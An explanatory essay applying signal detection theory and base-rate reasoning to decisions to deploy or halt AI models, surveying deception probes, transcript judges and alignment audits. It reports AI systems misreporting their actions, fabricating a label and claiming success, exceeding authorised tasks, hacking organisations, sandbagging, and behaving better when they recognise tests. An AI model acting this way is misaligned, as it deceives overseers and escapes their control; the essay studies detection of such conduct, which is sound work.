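# Signal detection, alarm fatigue and warnings of AI misalignment

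## The decision to deploy or halt as a detection problem

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people and machines make yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s for radar operators and for listeners in hearing experiments, and it later spread to medicine, weather forecasting and airport security. AI developers face the same type of decision. Before releasing a model, or while it is running, they may see signs of misalignment, meaning that the model pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend and would reject. They must then either deploy (release the model or keep it running) or halt (delay, restrict or stop it) without knowing whether the model is actually misaligned.

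A warning here is any report that a model is or may become dangerously misaligned. Many warnings lead to nothing visible, and people who have heard several fruitless alarms may respond less to the next one. Hospital researchers call this alarm fatigue, and researchers who study storm warnings call it a cry-wolf effect. Responding less can be sensible, since a source that is often wrong deserves less weight, but it can also be a systematic mistake. Telling which it is depends on how good the evidence behind the warnings was.

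### A failed test before a launch

In September 2026, OpenAI was weeks away from launching a model named GPT-6.1 Astra when internal tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests Astra gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. It was also better than its predecessor at finishing complex work. OpenAI shelved the launch. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

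Neither journalist reports how many runs went wrong, or out of how many, and a count alone would not have settled whether to deploy the model. A few deceptive runs may come from a disposition that would reappear among millions of users, or from ambiguous instructions, a contrived set-up or a grader's misreading. The model either has such a disposition or does not, and the developer can either deploy or halt, so there are four possible outcomes.

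| Outcome | Model and decision | For the developer | For the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Dangerous, halted | Loses time and revenue, but can look for the cause before anyone suffers | Escapes the harm, usually without knowing it |
| Miss | Dangerous, deployed | Earns at first, then faces an incident, legal claims and perhaps a forced withdrawal | Bears the harm |
| False alarm | Safe, halted | Loses time and revenue for nothing | Waits for a useful product |
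| Correct rejection | Safe, deployed | Earns from the release | Gets the product at no unusual risk |

On the day of a halt, the developer loses as much from a hit as from a false alarm, and the loss can be large. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a six-week delay as substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies.

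### Overlapping evidence

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* explains the core idea with the example of a person on a foggy street who hears what may be footsteps, sees a faint outline and catches a trace of cologne. The brain combines these clues into a single number, the strength of the evidence that someone is approaching. That number is higher on average when someone is there. But the fog, the sounds and the nervous system itself all vary, so the evidence is sometimes strong when the street is empty or weak when someone is approaching.

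A test for deception has the same structure. Suppose the score is the share of runs in which a model misreports its own actions. Safe models will not all score zero, because instructions are sometimes unclear and graders make mistakes. Some dangerous models will score low, because the tests never included the situations in which they deceive. On a plot, the scores of many safe models form one hump, and the scores of many dangerous models form a second hump further to the right that overlaps the first. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the same overlap with invented numbers for glaucoma. In its example, pressure readings run from 0 to 40 in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased ones, so any reading between 10 and 40 could come from either.

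Two quantities describe the situation. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two humps, in units of their common standard deviation σ:

d′ = (average of dangerous models − average of safe models) / σ

The threshold, which the theory calls the criterion, is the strength of evidence at which the decision-maker says yes, and here yes means halt. The quality of the test fixes d′. The developer chooses the threshold. If both humps are normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal width, and the threshold t lies t standard deviations above the average safe model, then

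hit rate = Φ(d′ − t)  and  false-alarm rate = Φ(−t),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x.

Suppose 100 dangerous and 100 safe models take the test. The numbers are equal for convenience, but the real share of dangerous models, the base rate, greatly affects how far an alarm can be trusted. The second and third rows below use a pair of results that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science works through for a memory test, and the other rows follow from the formulas.

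| d′ | Threshold t | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 (strict) | 50 | 50 | 2 | 98 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 84 | 16 | 16 | 84 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 (lenient) | 98 | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 98 | 2 | 16 | 84 |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 93 | 7 | 7 | 93 |

With d′ at 2.0, lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.0 stops 14 more dangerous models and 34 more safe ones. Raising it to 2.0 clears nearly all the safe models but lets half of the dangerous ones through. Across these three rows, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. A better test can reduce both. With d′ at 3.0 and the threshold still at 1.0, misses fall from 16 to 2 while false alarms stay the same, and with the threshold at 1.5, both kinds of error fall to 7.

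*Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns) collects published values of d′ and finds that most diagnostic tests fall between 1.0 and 2.0. Tornado forecasts score 1.0 and the PSA blood test for prostate cancer 2.0. For the polygraph, probably the nearest human counterpart to a deception test on a model, one source gives 1.5 to 2.3 and another 2.7. If a misalignment test matched the lower of those polygraph estimates, a threshold midway between the peaks of the two distributions would miss roughly 13 to 23 percent of dangerous cases and raise false alarms on the same share of safe ones. Reducing both error rates to 1 percent would require a d′ above 4.5. With a weaker test, a developer can keep one error rate that low only by accepting a higher rate of the other. At a d′ of 1.0, holding false alarms to 1 percent means missing about 90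 percent of the dangerous cases.

### The hit-rate curve

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, a name that came from engineers. It starts in the lower left corner, where the developer halts no models, and ends in the upper right, where it halts them all. A worthless test gives a straight diagonal, and a better test gives a curve that bows further towards the upper left. The slope at any point is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a score at that threshold is from a dangerous model than from a safe one. The area under the curve is the probability that the test scores a dangerous model higher than a safe one. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for a perfect test, and a d′ of 2.0 corresponds to about 0.92.

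The curve helps prevent the common error of judging a test by its hits alone. Swets and colleagues imagine a mammography threshold that catches 80 percent of cancers and wrongly flags 20 percent of healthy women, and a more lenient one that catches 95 percent and wrongly flags 50 percent. The two pairs correspond to d′ values of about 1.7 and 1.6, which give practically the same curve, so the second threshold catches more cancers only because it takes less evidence to flag a woman. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an extreme example in which someone studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw that one" every time. The score is perfect, but the person may remember nothing. Similarly, a developer whose new test flags every deliberately misaligned model has shown very little until it also runs the test on safe models. The best point on the curve for the developer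 to operate at then depends on the base rate and on how bad each kind of error is.

### From radar to the clinic

Signal detection theory came out of military research. At the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group in the 1950s, according to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers on ideal signal detectors. Radar operators faced the practical version of the problem when they had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise. Peterson and Birdsall's colleague Wilson "Spike" Tanner applied the mathematics to psychophysics, the measurement of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, where researchers had long counted hits and made only rough corrections for false alarms. David Green and John Swets extended the work, and their 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, became the standard text. L. B. Lusted applied the approach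 to medical decisions in a 1971 article in *Science*, and Swets later played a large part in applying it to diagnosis.

In the Mackworth Clock experiment, an early application of signal detection theory, observers watch a pointer tick round a dial and report the occasional jump of double length. After an hour or so, they may miss one in every four or five of these jumps. EBSCO's *Signal detection theory* notes that when signals are very rare, observers often give fewer false alarms over the same period too, with no measurable loss of discrimination, which means they have raised their threshold for reporting a signal. When a nurse or a safety team begins to let alarms pass, the cause could likewise be either worse discrimination or a higher threshold.

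### Three kinds of AI warning

Test results, incidents and forecasts fit the signal detection framework very differently, although people speak of AI warnings as if they formed a single series.

A test result, like the one that stopped Astra, concerns a single model. The developer can repeat the test, run it on other models and set the threshold before seeing the score. In principle, the developer can also measure the false-alarm rate.

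An incident is something a running model has already done. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several from 2026. In July OpenAI attributed a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to its own AI, which had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic disclosed that its systems had hacked three organisations, and Meta and Google reported similar intrusions. Nobody doubts that these incidents occurred, but it is unclear what they are evidence of. Meta, for example, said its model had access to the internet because of a misconfiguration during a security test. Sometimes it is also unclear whose model was responsible. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported attempts on a Canadian government website but declined to attribute them confidently to OpenAI.

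Several of these incidents began as evaluations, so a single event can be both a failed test and real damage to an outsider. Small test suites can also easily miss such breaches. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found three victims. If each breach came from one run, the rate is about one in 47,000, and a suite of 1,000 similar runs would have about a 98% chance of showing no breach.

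A forecast is a person's judgement about models that do not yet exist, so nobody can check it by repeating a test run. In November 2026 Axios published warnings from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, and International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays one researcher's prediction that if developers keep making models much smarter, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". This prediction is conditional, so if developers heed it and stop, nobody learns whether it was right. A forecaster's poor record is a reason to doubt that forecaster's next prediction, but it gives almost no reason to doubt a deception test that a different team ran last week.

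### Where the scheme strains

Misalignment comes in degrees, whereas signal detection theory in its simple form assumes that the danger is either present or absent. Astra deceived more than its predecessor but was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping short of finishing a task. Jain said it was difficult to balance staying within scope with pushing through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. A developer therefore sets two cutoffs, one for how much unauthorised behaviour makes a model dangerous and one for how much evidence of such behaviour is enough to halt. Only the second is the threshold. The first is easy to move after the fact, and moving it reclassifies models as dangerous or safe. This turns false alarms into hits, or hits into false alarms, even though the models, the test and the decisions stay the same.

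Halting also takes different forms. OpenAI cancelled Astra's launch but hopes to build later models on the same base, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, delayed the early training of its next one until January and introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI for research on future models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. Swets and colleagues partly address this variety by allowing two or three thresholds at once, each tied to a stronger action. Weak evidence might call for more testing, stronger evidence for restricted access, and the strongest for a stop. Anthropic's training delay fits even this scheme poorly, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, and none of the four outcomes describes a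 halt without a particular alarm.

The most serious difficulty is that the outcome may never become known. Swets and colleagues stress that nobody can score a diagnosis without an independent way to establish the truth. Doctors can use surgery and autopsy, though mainly for patients who test positive; for the rest, they rely on years of follow-up without symptoms. AI developers are in the opposite position, because a halted model never meets the users it might have harmed, so a hit and a false alarm leave much the same record. The developer can investigate further, but if it relies on the original deception test to decide whether the model was dangerous, it scores the test against itself. A deployed model does get follow-up, but only if someone looks. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026, but Google didn't disclose it until September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street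 Journal*, so an outsider who scored Google's decisions in July would have had no reason to record a miss.

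## What a positive misalignment test is worth

A developer that halts a model after a positive test rarely learns whether the decision was right, so it has to judge the result by the test's record on other models known to be deceptive or honest. Researchers have compiled such records for several methods since 2025. Most methods do well on material similar to their training data but often do much worse on other material. Even when a test's false positive and false negative rates are reliable, the probability that a flagged model is misaligned also depends on the base rate of misalignment.

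### Probes that read a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that works on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers collect activations from honest and dishonest answers, train the classifier to tell them apart, and run it on new answers. In principle, a probe can detect a lie even when the answer's text seems sincere.

In the best-known early result, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations, on pairs of prompts that called for honesty or dishonesty. They reported a hit rate of at least 96 percent with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute. They could match that hit rate only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold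 from the scores of single tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole answers. When they set the threshold as the original paper describes, the same probe's hit rate fell to 73.2 percent.

The team then tried four detectors on two kinds of lies. For the easier kind, it used 64 different prompts to instruct open models to lie about trivia. For the harder kind, it built 13 "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a fault. One of them assumes that every user is a woman, uses feminine endings when it translates into French, and denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The team reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate. Guessing would score 0.5. The number in brackets is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which follows from the balanced accuracy.

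| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of Goldowsky-Dill's type | 0.85 (70 points) | 0.52 (4 points) |
| Probe applied after asking "did you lie?" (the team's own) | 0.81 (62 points) | 0.65 (30 points) |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 (70 points) | 0.50 (0 points) |

A probe like Goldowsky-Dill's was therefore hardly more likely to flag a trained lie than an honest answer. Part of the problem was again the threshold, which the team had set so that the probe would flag 1 percent of ordinary chatbot answers. The probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.75. That corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0, the same as for tornado forecasts. The fourth detector, another AI model that reads the suspect model's written reasoning, reached an area of 0.82. But the team had kept only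 lies in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which it acknowledges favoured a detector that reads reasoning.

A few months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI got much better results on some of the same models in *Telling FIBS*. They trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The area under the curve was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five models, just above 0.8 on two, and 0.63 on a model trained to underperform in mathematics. These figures come from the team that built the probes, and a much simpler method performed just as well. Comparing the probabilities the model gave "yes" and "no" when asked whether it had answered truthfully produced a median area of 0.913, against 0.908 for the team's largest type of probe.

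Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with users of the free tier. The probe caught 94 percent of the model's denials to business customers, with a false alarm rate of 2 percent. At the same false alarm rate, it caught only 2 percent of the same denials to free users, which is no better than flagging answers at random. The team suggests that the model in its free-tier role may not "believe" that it has the goal, in which case the denial is not a lie and the probe is working correctly. Even then, a developer who tested the model only in its free-tier role could clear it for release without discovering that it steers business customers.

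The type of lie matters as much as the role. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, ran one linear probe on a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. The probe flagged 99 percent of the lies in a game where the model had to convince a user of something false about itself, 10 percent of the denials of knowing a user's gender, and none of the false denials of hazardous knowledge. It also flagged 76 percent of deliberately wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, but the area under the ROC curve for that group was 0.31, so honest answers usually scored higher than lies. An ROC curve that passes through hit rate h and false-alarm rate f has an area of at least h × (1 − f). Here f must therefore be at least 0.59, which means the probe must also have flagged most of the honest answers.

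The activations do seem to contain the information. When Moustafa and colleagues fitted a fresh probe to half the cases of each type and tested it on the other half, the areas ran from 0.82 to 1.00 at the same depth in the network. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, likewise blames narrow training data. Probes trained on more varied styles of text reached areas of about 0.98 on styles absent from their training data, in two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. Broader data may well improve probes, but developers can't add examples of a kind of deception that nobody has yet seen.

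### Detectors that read transcripts

Other detectors work from the record of what a model said and did. For *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built 477 everyday office and shopping tasks that put an AI agent under some pressure, such as a notice from a supposed authority or a broken file. In one task, the agent had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this, while another wrote its own "label", emailed it under the original filename and reported success. The second agent got the higher score for completing the task. An AI judge compared each agent's report with the log of its actions and marked the misleading reports.

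The team then used the judge's verdicts to train and test a probe. They ran the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read its activations, so the probe used no activations from the model that had misreported. On runs by Google's Gemini models, the probe's area under the curve for outright false claims was 0.979, close to the perfect score of 1, but its error rates were less impressive.

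| False alarms (share of neutral turns) | Hits (of 37 runs with false claims) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 (100%) |

If the scores followed the simple theory's two bell curves of equal width, an area under the ROC curve of 0.979 would imply a hit rate of about 71 percent at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The measured hit rate was 19 percent. The comparison is rough, because Zhang and colleagues count hits per run and false alarms per turn, and an average run lasts 16 turns. But it shows that a developer cannot infer the error rates at a strict threshold from the area, which averages over all thresholds, including ones no developer would use.

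*AgentDecept* covers one kind of failure in depth. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) covers ten, including deception, reward hacking (exploiting the scoring of a task instead of doing it) and power seeking, across 44 benchmarks. The researchers used Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers questions about a text with probabilities, through the company's public interface. With one generic question per benchmark, Jev reached a median area under the curve of 0.886. The paper does not report paired error rates, but assuming bell curves of equal width, that area means a d′ of about 1.7, which would give roughly 80 percent hits at 20 percent false alarms, or 27 percent hits at 1 percent. The models under test were also small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

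Jev's probabilities ranked cases well within a benchmark, but its average probability differed from the true share of failures by a median of 12.5 percentage points. A threshold that suits one benchmark can therefore be badly off on another. Guo and colleagues recommend fitting the threshold to ten labelled cases for each benchmark, but doing so slightly worsened the results on the benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels.

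### Audits of a whole model

In an automated alignment audit, an AI agent questions a model over many conversations and reports any hidden aim it finds. Researchers can practise on AuditBench, a 2026 collection of models with 14 planted behaviours that they are trained not to confess. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite work by AuditBench's lead author in which tools for reading activations did not help such an agent. Testing an audit on planted behaviours can measure only its hit rate, the share of those behaviours it finds.

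An audit also has to turn many answers into one verdict. Cooney and colleagues wrote 190 questions for their four AuditBench-type model organisms. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of honest answers and its errors are independent. An entirely honest model would then have an 85 percent chance of at least one flag over 190 questions. Treating a single flag as a positive result would halt most honest models, so the auditor needs a rule for how many flags count. The error rates that matter for a deploy-or-halt decision are those of this rule, measured on whole models.

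Those rates are hard to establish because there are so few models. An audit that caught all 13 faulty models it was tested on could still have a true miss rate of about 20 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show that the audit wrongly flags fewer than 1 percent of safe models, a team would have to run it on about 300 safe models without a false alarm. The models would also have to be different from one another, since 300 lightly altered copies of one model would largely repeat the same result.

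### Cases with a known answer

All these figures assume that someone knows which cases are really deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this assumption usually fails. They are concerned with strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to bring something about. In their examples, a stick insect misleads birds through its shape and an opossum plays dead by instinct, but a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Only the bluff resembles what developers fear. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice is probably closer to the opossum, so a detector that catches it may not catch a model that deceives strategically.

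An experimenter can tell the two apart only by varying what the other party knows and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Few test sets include such evidence. Smith and colleagues find two more reasons to doubt the labels.

One possible explanation for a positive result is role-play. A scenario in MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret agent whose President asks whether some documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also wrote stage directions about its posture and steady voice, much as a novelist would. In another test, a user says that a correct answer will help to build a bioweapon and demands a single letter in reply. Google's Gemma 3 often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately, which suggests it wasn't trying to deceive the user.

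A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. After a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, the researchers found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. A test that scored "I am Qwen" as a lie might therefore penalize a sincere answer.

Cooney and colleagues also point out a circularity. To show that a model is lying, a researcher must first show what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. Test sets therefore contain only lies that some method can already expose. They leave out the lies a developer most needs to catch, so the hit rate for those lies is probably lower than the published rates.

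Many labels also come from other AI models. In *AgentDecept* the judge was Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Gemini also produced the runs used to test the probe. Guo and colleagues found that Jev's median area was 0.949 where the labels were unvalidated, mostly verdicts of AI judges, and 0.872 where someone had checked the labels or could derive them from a known answer. The two groups contain different benchmarks, but Jev's higher score on unvalidated labels may partly reflect agreement with other AI models. On one benchmark, two AI judges given the same official instructions agreed hardly more often than chance. Even good labels contain errors that limit how precisely a test can measure false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74 percent of the labels in their training data are wrong. A test set with that much error could not distinguish a detector with 0.1 percent false alarms from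 one with 0.5 percent.

### Tests that the model recognises

A test estimates how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way during testing. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see prompts like MASK's in deployment. The larger and newer models mostly found them unconvincing, and much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Because that question invites suspicion, the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of each prompt's writer. It very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for MASK's prompts, but seldom for the real ones. These answers show that models can recognise tests when asked. They don't measure how often models behave differently as a result, since a model may not be considering whether it is being tested during the test itself.

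A model that recognizes it is being tested can cause a miss or a false alarm. A dangerous model may behave well because it suspects a test. If half of all dangerous models did this, a detector with a 95 percent hit rate on the rest would catch 47.5 percent of the total. A harmless model may treat the scene as fiction and play the villain, causing a false alarm. Cooney and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model lies clumsily while researchers are measuring a detector and more subtly afterwards. They know of no direct study of this in lie detection, but if it happened, the detector's published hit rate would be wrong from the start.

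If Google's models are typical, more capable models also tend to be better at recognizing tests, so a hit rate measured on last year's models may be too high for this year's. This weakens a clean result more than a positive one, because detecting a test gives a model an incentive to behave well and usually none to misbehave.

### From error rates to predictive value

Suppose the error rates do carry over, and a detector catches 95 percent of misaligned models and wrongly flags 1 percent of safe ones. If 2 percent of 10,000 models are misaligned, the detector flags 190 of the 200 misaligned models and 98 of the 9,800 safe ones. So 190 of the 288 alarms are true, or 66 percent.

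If only 0.1 percent of the models are misaligned, there are 10 such models, and the detector flags 9.5 of them on average. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 safe ones, so only 9 percent of its alarms are true. The detector is as good as before, but 1 percent of the safe models now outnumbers all the misaligned ones.

The share of alarms that are true is the predictive value. Write b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate. A share b × h of all models is both misaligned and flagged, and a share (1 − b) × f is safe and flagged. Bayes' rule, the general formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

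predictive value = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f).

It is often easier to work with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × h / f.

The fraction h / f is the likelihood ratio of an alarm, a property of the test that equals 95 here. An alarm multiplies the odds of misalignment by 95 whatever the base rate, so even at a base rate of 0.1 percent it raises the probability about ninetyfold, to about 9 percent. A developer who dismisses the alarm because "nine out of ten alarms are false" overlooks this increase. Whether 9 percent is enough to halt depends on how harmful each error would be, halting for a false alarm or continuing with a misaligned model.

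The formula gives the following values for some of the error rates above.

| Detector | Hits | False alarms | Base rate 10% | Base rate 2% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 1% | 91% | 66% | 9% |
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe, as corrected by Cooney and colleagues | 73.2% | 1% | 89% | 60% | 7% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, business customers | 94% | 2% | 84% | 49% | 4% |
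| Jev at a middling threshold (inferred from its area) | 80% | 20% | 31% | 8% | 0.4% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, free users | 2% | 2% | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |

In this table, the false alarm rate affects predictive value more than the hit rate does. The corrected probe misses over a quarter of the lies, while the FAR.AI probe misses 6 percent, but the corrected probe has the higher predictive value because it raises half as many false alarms. In the last row, an alarm leaves the probability at the base rate. Except in the invented example, the rates describe single answers or runs, so they should be combined with the share of answers or runs that are deceptive. To use the table for whole models, a developer would need error rates for whole models.

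A negative result works the same way, with a likelihood ratio of (1 − h) / (1 − f). For the 95 percent detector this is about 0.05, so a pass cuts a 2 percent risk to 0.1 percent. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave safely, the ratio rises to 0.53 and a pass cuts the risk only to 1.1 percent. This evasion weakens alarms less, lowering their predictive value from 66 to 49 percent.

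### How common is misalignment?

Doctors can look up how many people of a given age have a disease, but nobody has a comparable figure for misalignment in AI models. The available counts depend heavily on what one counts.

The base rate depends on the reference class, the group of cases to which the new one belongs. In *AgentDecept*, the judge reached a clear verdict on 4,080 runs by nine models and found 424 of them, or 10.4 percent, deceptive. The share ranged from none of 472 runs for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the overall rate doesn't describe any particular model. If we count models instead of runs, the base rate depends on how often a model must deceive to be counted. Eight of the nine deceived at least once, five did so in more than a tenth of their runs, and one in more than a fifth. The tasks were chosen to put the agents under pressure, so these figures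 overstate how often the same models misreport in ordinary work.

Even if a test finds no deceptive runs out of 472, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6 percent, or some 6,000 deceptive runs in a million. Undecided cases can add more uncertainty than this. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the judge found 7 deceptive runs out of 405, a rate of 1.7 percent, but reached no clear verdict on another 72. If all of those were deceptive, the rate would be nearly 17 percent.

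The definition of misalignment affects the numbers just as much. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a software engineering benchmark, distinguishes active from passive deception. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 deceived in 2.5 percent of the active tasks and 44.2 percent of the passive ones. If a detector caught 95 percent of deceptions and raised false alarms in 1 percent of honest cases on both kinds of task, 71 percent of its alarms would be true on the active tasks and 99 percent on the passive ones. A developer could therefore make its alarms look far more trustworthy by adopting the broader definition, without learning anything about the narrower kind of deception. Strategic deception like the poker player's is narrower still, and there is no count of how often it occurs.

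The base rate is likely to change as models become more capable. In *AgentDecept*, the newer model from each of the three big American developers deceived less than the older one.

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, 15.0% | GPT-6 Astra, 1.7% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 24.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 16.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 12.7% | Claude Opus 5, 0% |

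These pairs differ in size and price as well as age, and three pairs are too few to establish a trend. GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI shelved, showed the opposite pattern. A falling rate is also ambiguous, because either better behaviour or better recognition of tests would produce it. Forms of deception that require planning may become possible only in more capable models, in which case a long record of harmless models would be weak evidence that the next one is harmless.

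When the base rate is so uncertain, it can help to calculate the rate above which an alarm is more likely true than false, which is f / (h + f). This threshold is about 1 percent for the 95 percent detector and 20 percent for a detector with 80 percent hits and 20 percent false alarms. Two people who disagree about whether the base rate is 3 or 10 percent can still agree that an alarm from the better detector is probably true. If one of them instead thinks the base rate is 0.1 percent, they will disagree about the alarm even if they agree on the test's hit and false alarm rates.

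### When several tests agree

A developer that doubts one alarm can run a second test. If the two tests err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, one alarm from the 95 percent detector gives a 9 percent probability of misalignment, and a second raises it to 90 percent.

That rise assumes that the tests' errors are independent. Suppose instead that half of each test's false alarms come from a quirk that triggers both tests. Each test still wrongly flags 1 percent of safe models, but 0.5 percent of safe models trigger both, compared with 0.01 percent if the errors were independent. The probability of misalignment after two alarms is then 15 percent instead of 90. Adding more tests with the same flaw hardly helps, because at least 0.5 percent of safe models will fail all of them. The combined likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed 200, and the probability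 cannot exceed 17 percent.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence of such a flaw in probes. The team collected linear probes from earlier studies, including Goldowsky-Dill's and the "did you lie?" probe. They gave a model a sum such as 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They then compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". A lie detector should rate the correct answer as more honest. On Meta's Llama 3.3, all but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answer as more honest, with areas under the ROC curve from 0.03 to 0.39. The exception got every case backwards in another of the team's tests. The probes seem to have partly learned to detect disobedience, because in much of their training data the dishonest answers also broke a rule the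 model normally follows. An honest model that ignores a formatting instruction could therefore set off several probes at once, and a developer might mistake their agreement for confirmation.

The team's new probe passed this test perfectly, but the researchers had built its training data to remove this flaw, and they expect other flaws remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for known flaws almost perfectly but still scored 0.17 on role-played falsehoods.

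Clean results can be correlated too. If each test misses 5 percent of dangerous models and the errors are independent, only 0.25 percent will pass two tests. But if the models that pass the first test do so because they recognise tests, the same 5 percent will pass later ones, and many passes will be little better evidence of safety than one.

Developers can check for shared false alarms without knowing the cause by running both tests on the same honest cases and counting how often both go off. If each test has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a thousand honest cases should produce about 0.1 double alarms when the errors are independent, and about 5 when half of each test's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the other test.

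## The costs of error and the threshold for halting

Even an alarm that is probably false can justify a halt if a misaligned model would do enough damage. Weather forecasters and doctors have long used a simple rule for such decisions, and it also gives the threshold at which a developer should act on a test result.

### The break-even probability

Let C be the cost of halting and L the larger loss from deploying a dangerously misaligned model. In the simplest version of the rule, a halt costs C whether the model is dangerous or safe, and it prevents the whole of L. Deploying a safe model costs nothing. If q is the probability of danger once the test results are in, halting costs C and deploying costs q × L on average. The developer should therefore halt when

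q > C / L.

The break-even probability is C/L, where C is the cost of a halt and L is the loss. At that probability, the expected loss from continuing equals the cost of halting. If the loss would be a hundred times the cost of a halt, C/L is 1 percent.

The developer has to work out q from the base rate p and a test score. In odds, the condition above becomes q/(1 − q) > C/(L − C). The score multiplies the original odds, p/(1 − p), by its likelihood ratio, so the developer should halt when

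likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × C / (L − C).

The rarer the danger and the more expensive the halt, the stronger the evidence has to be. The quality of the test, d′, determines how often a dangerous model will produce evidence that strong, but it does not appear in the formula.

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model, and *Predictability and economic value* traces it to Ångström in 1922. A user can pay C to protect against a hazard such as ice on the road, or do nothing and risk losing L. In an example from Palmer and Richardson (2014), *Decisions, decisions…!*, protection costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should act once the forecast probability passes 0.1. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, says this ratio is typical for users of weather warnings. He also shows that the best operating point on the ROC curve is where the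 slope equals the right-hand side of the formula above.

Doctors reached the same rule by asking how probable a disease must be before treatment does more good than harm. In the model that Pauker and Kassirer developed, the answer is

treatment threshold = 1 / (1 + benefit / harm),

where the benefit is what a sick patient gains from treatment and the harm is what a healthy one loses. For a halt, the benefit is L − C and the harm is C, which gives C/L again.

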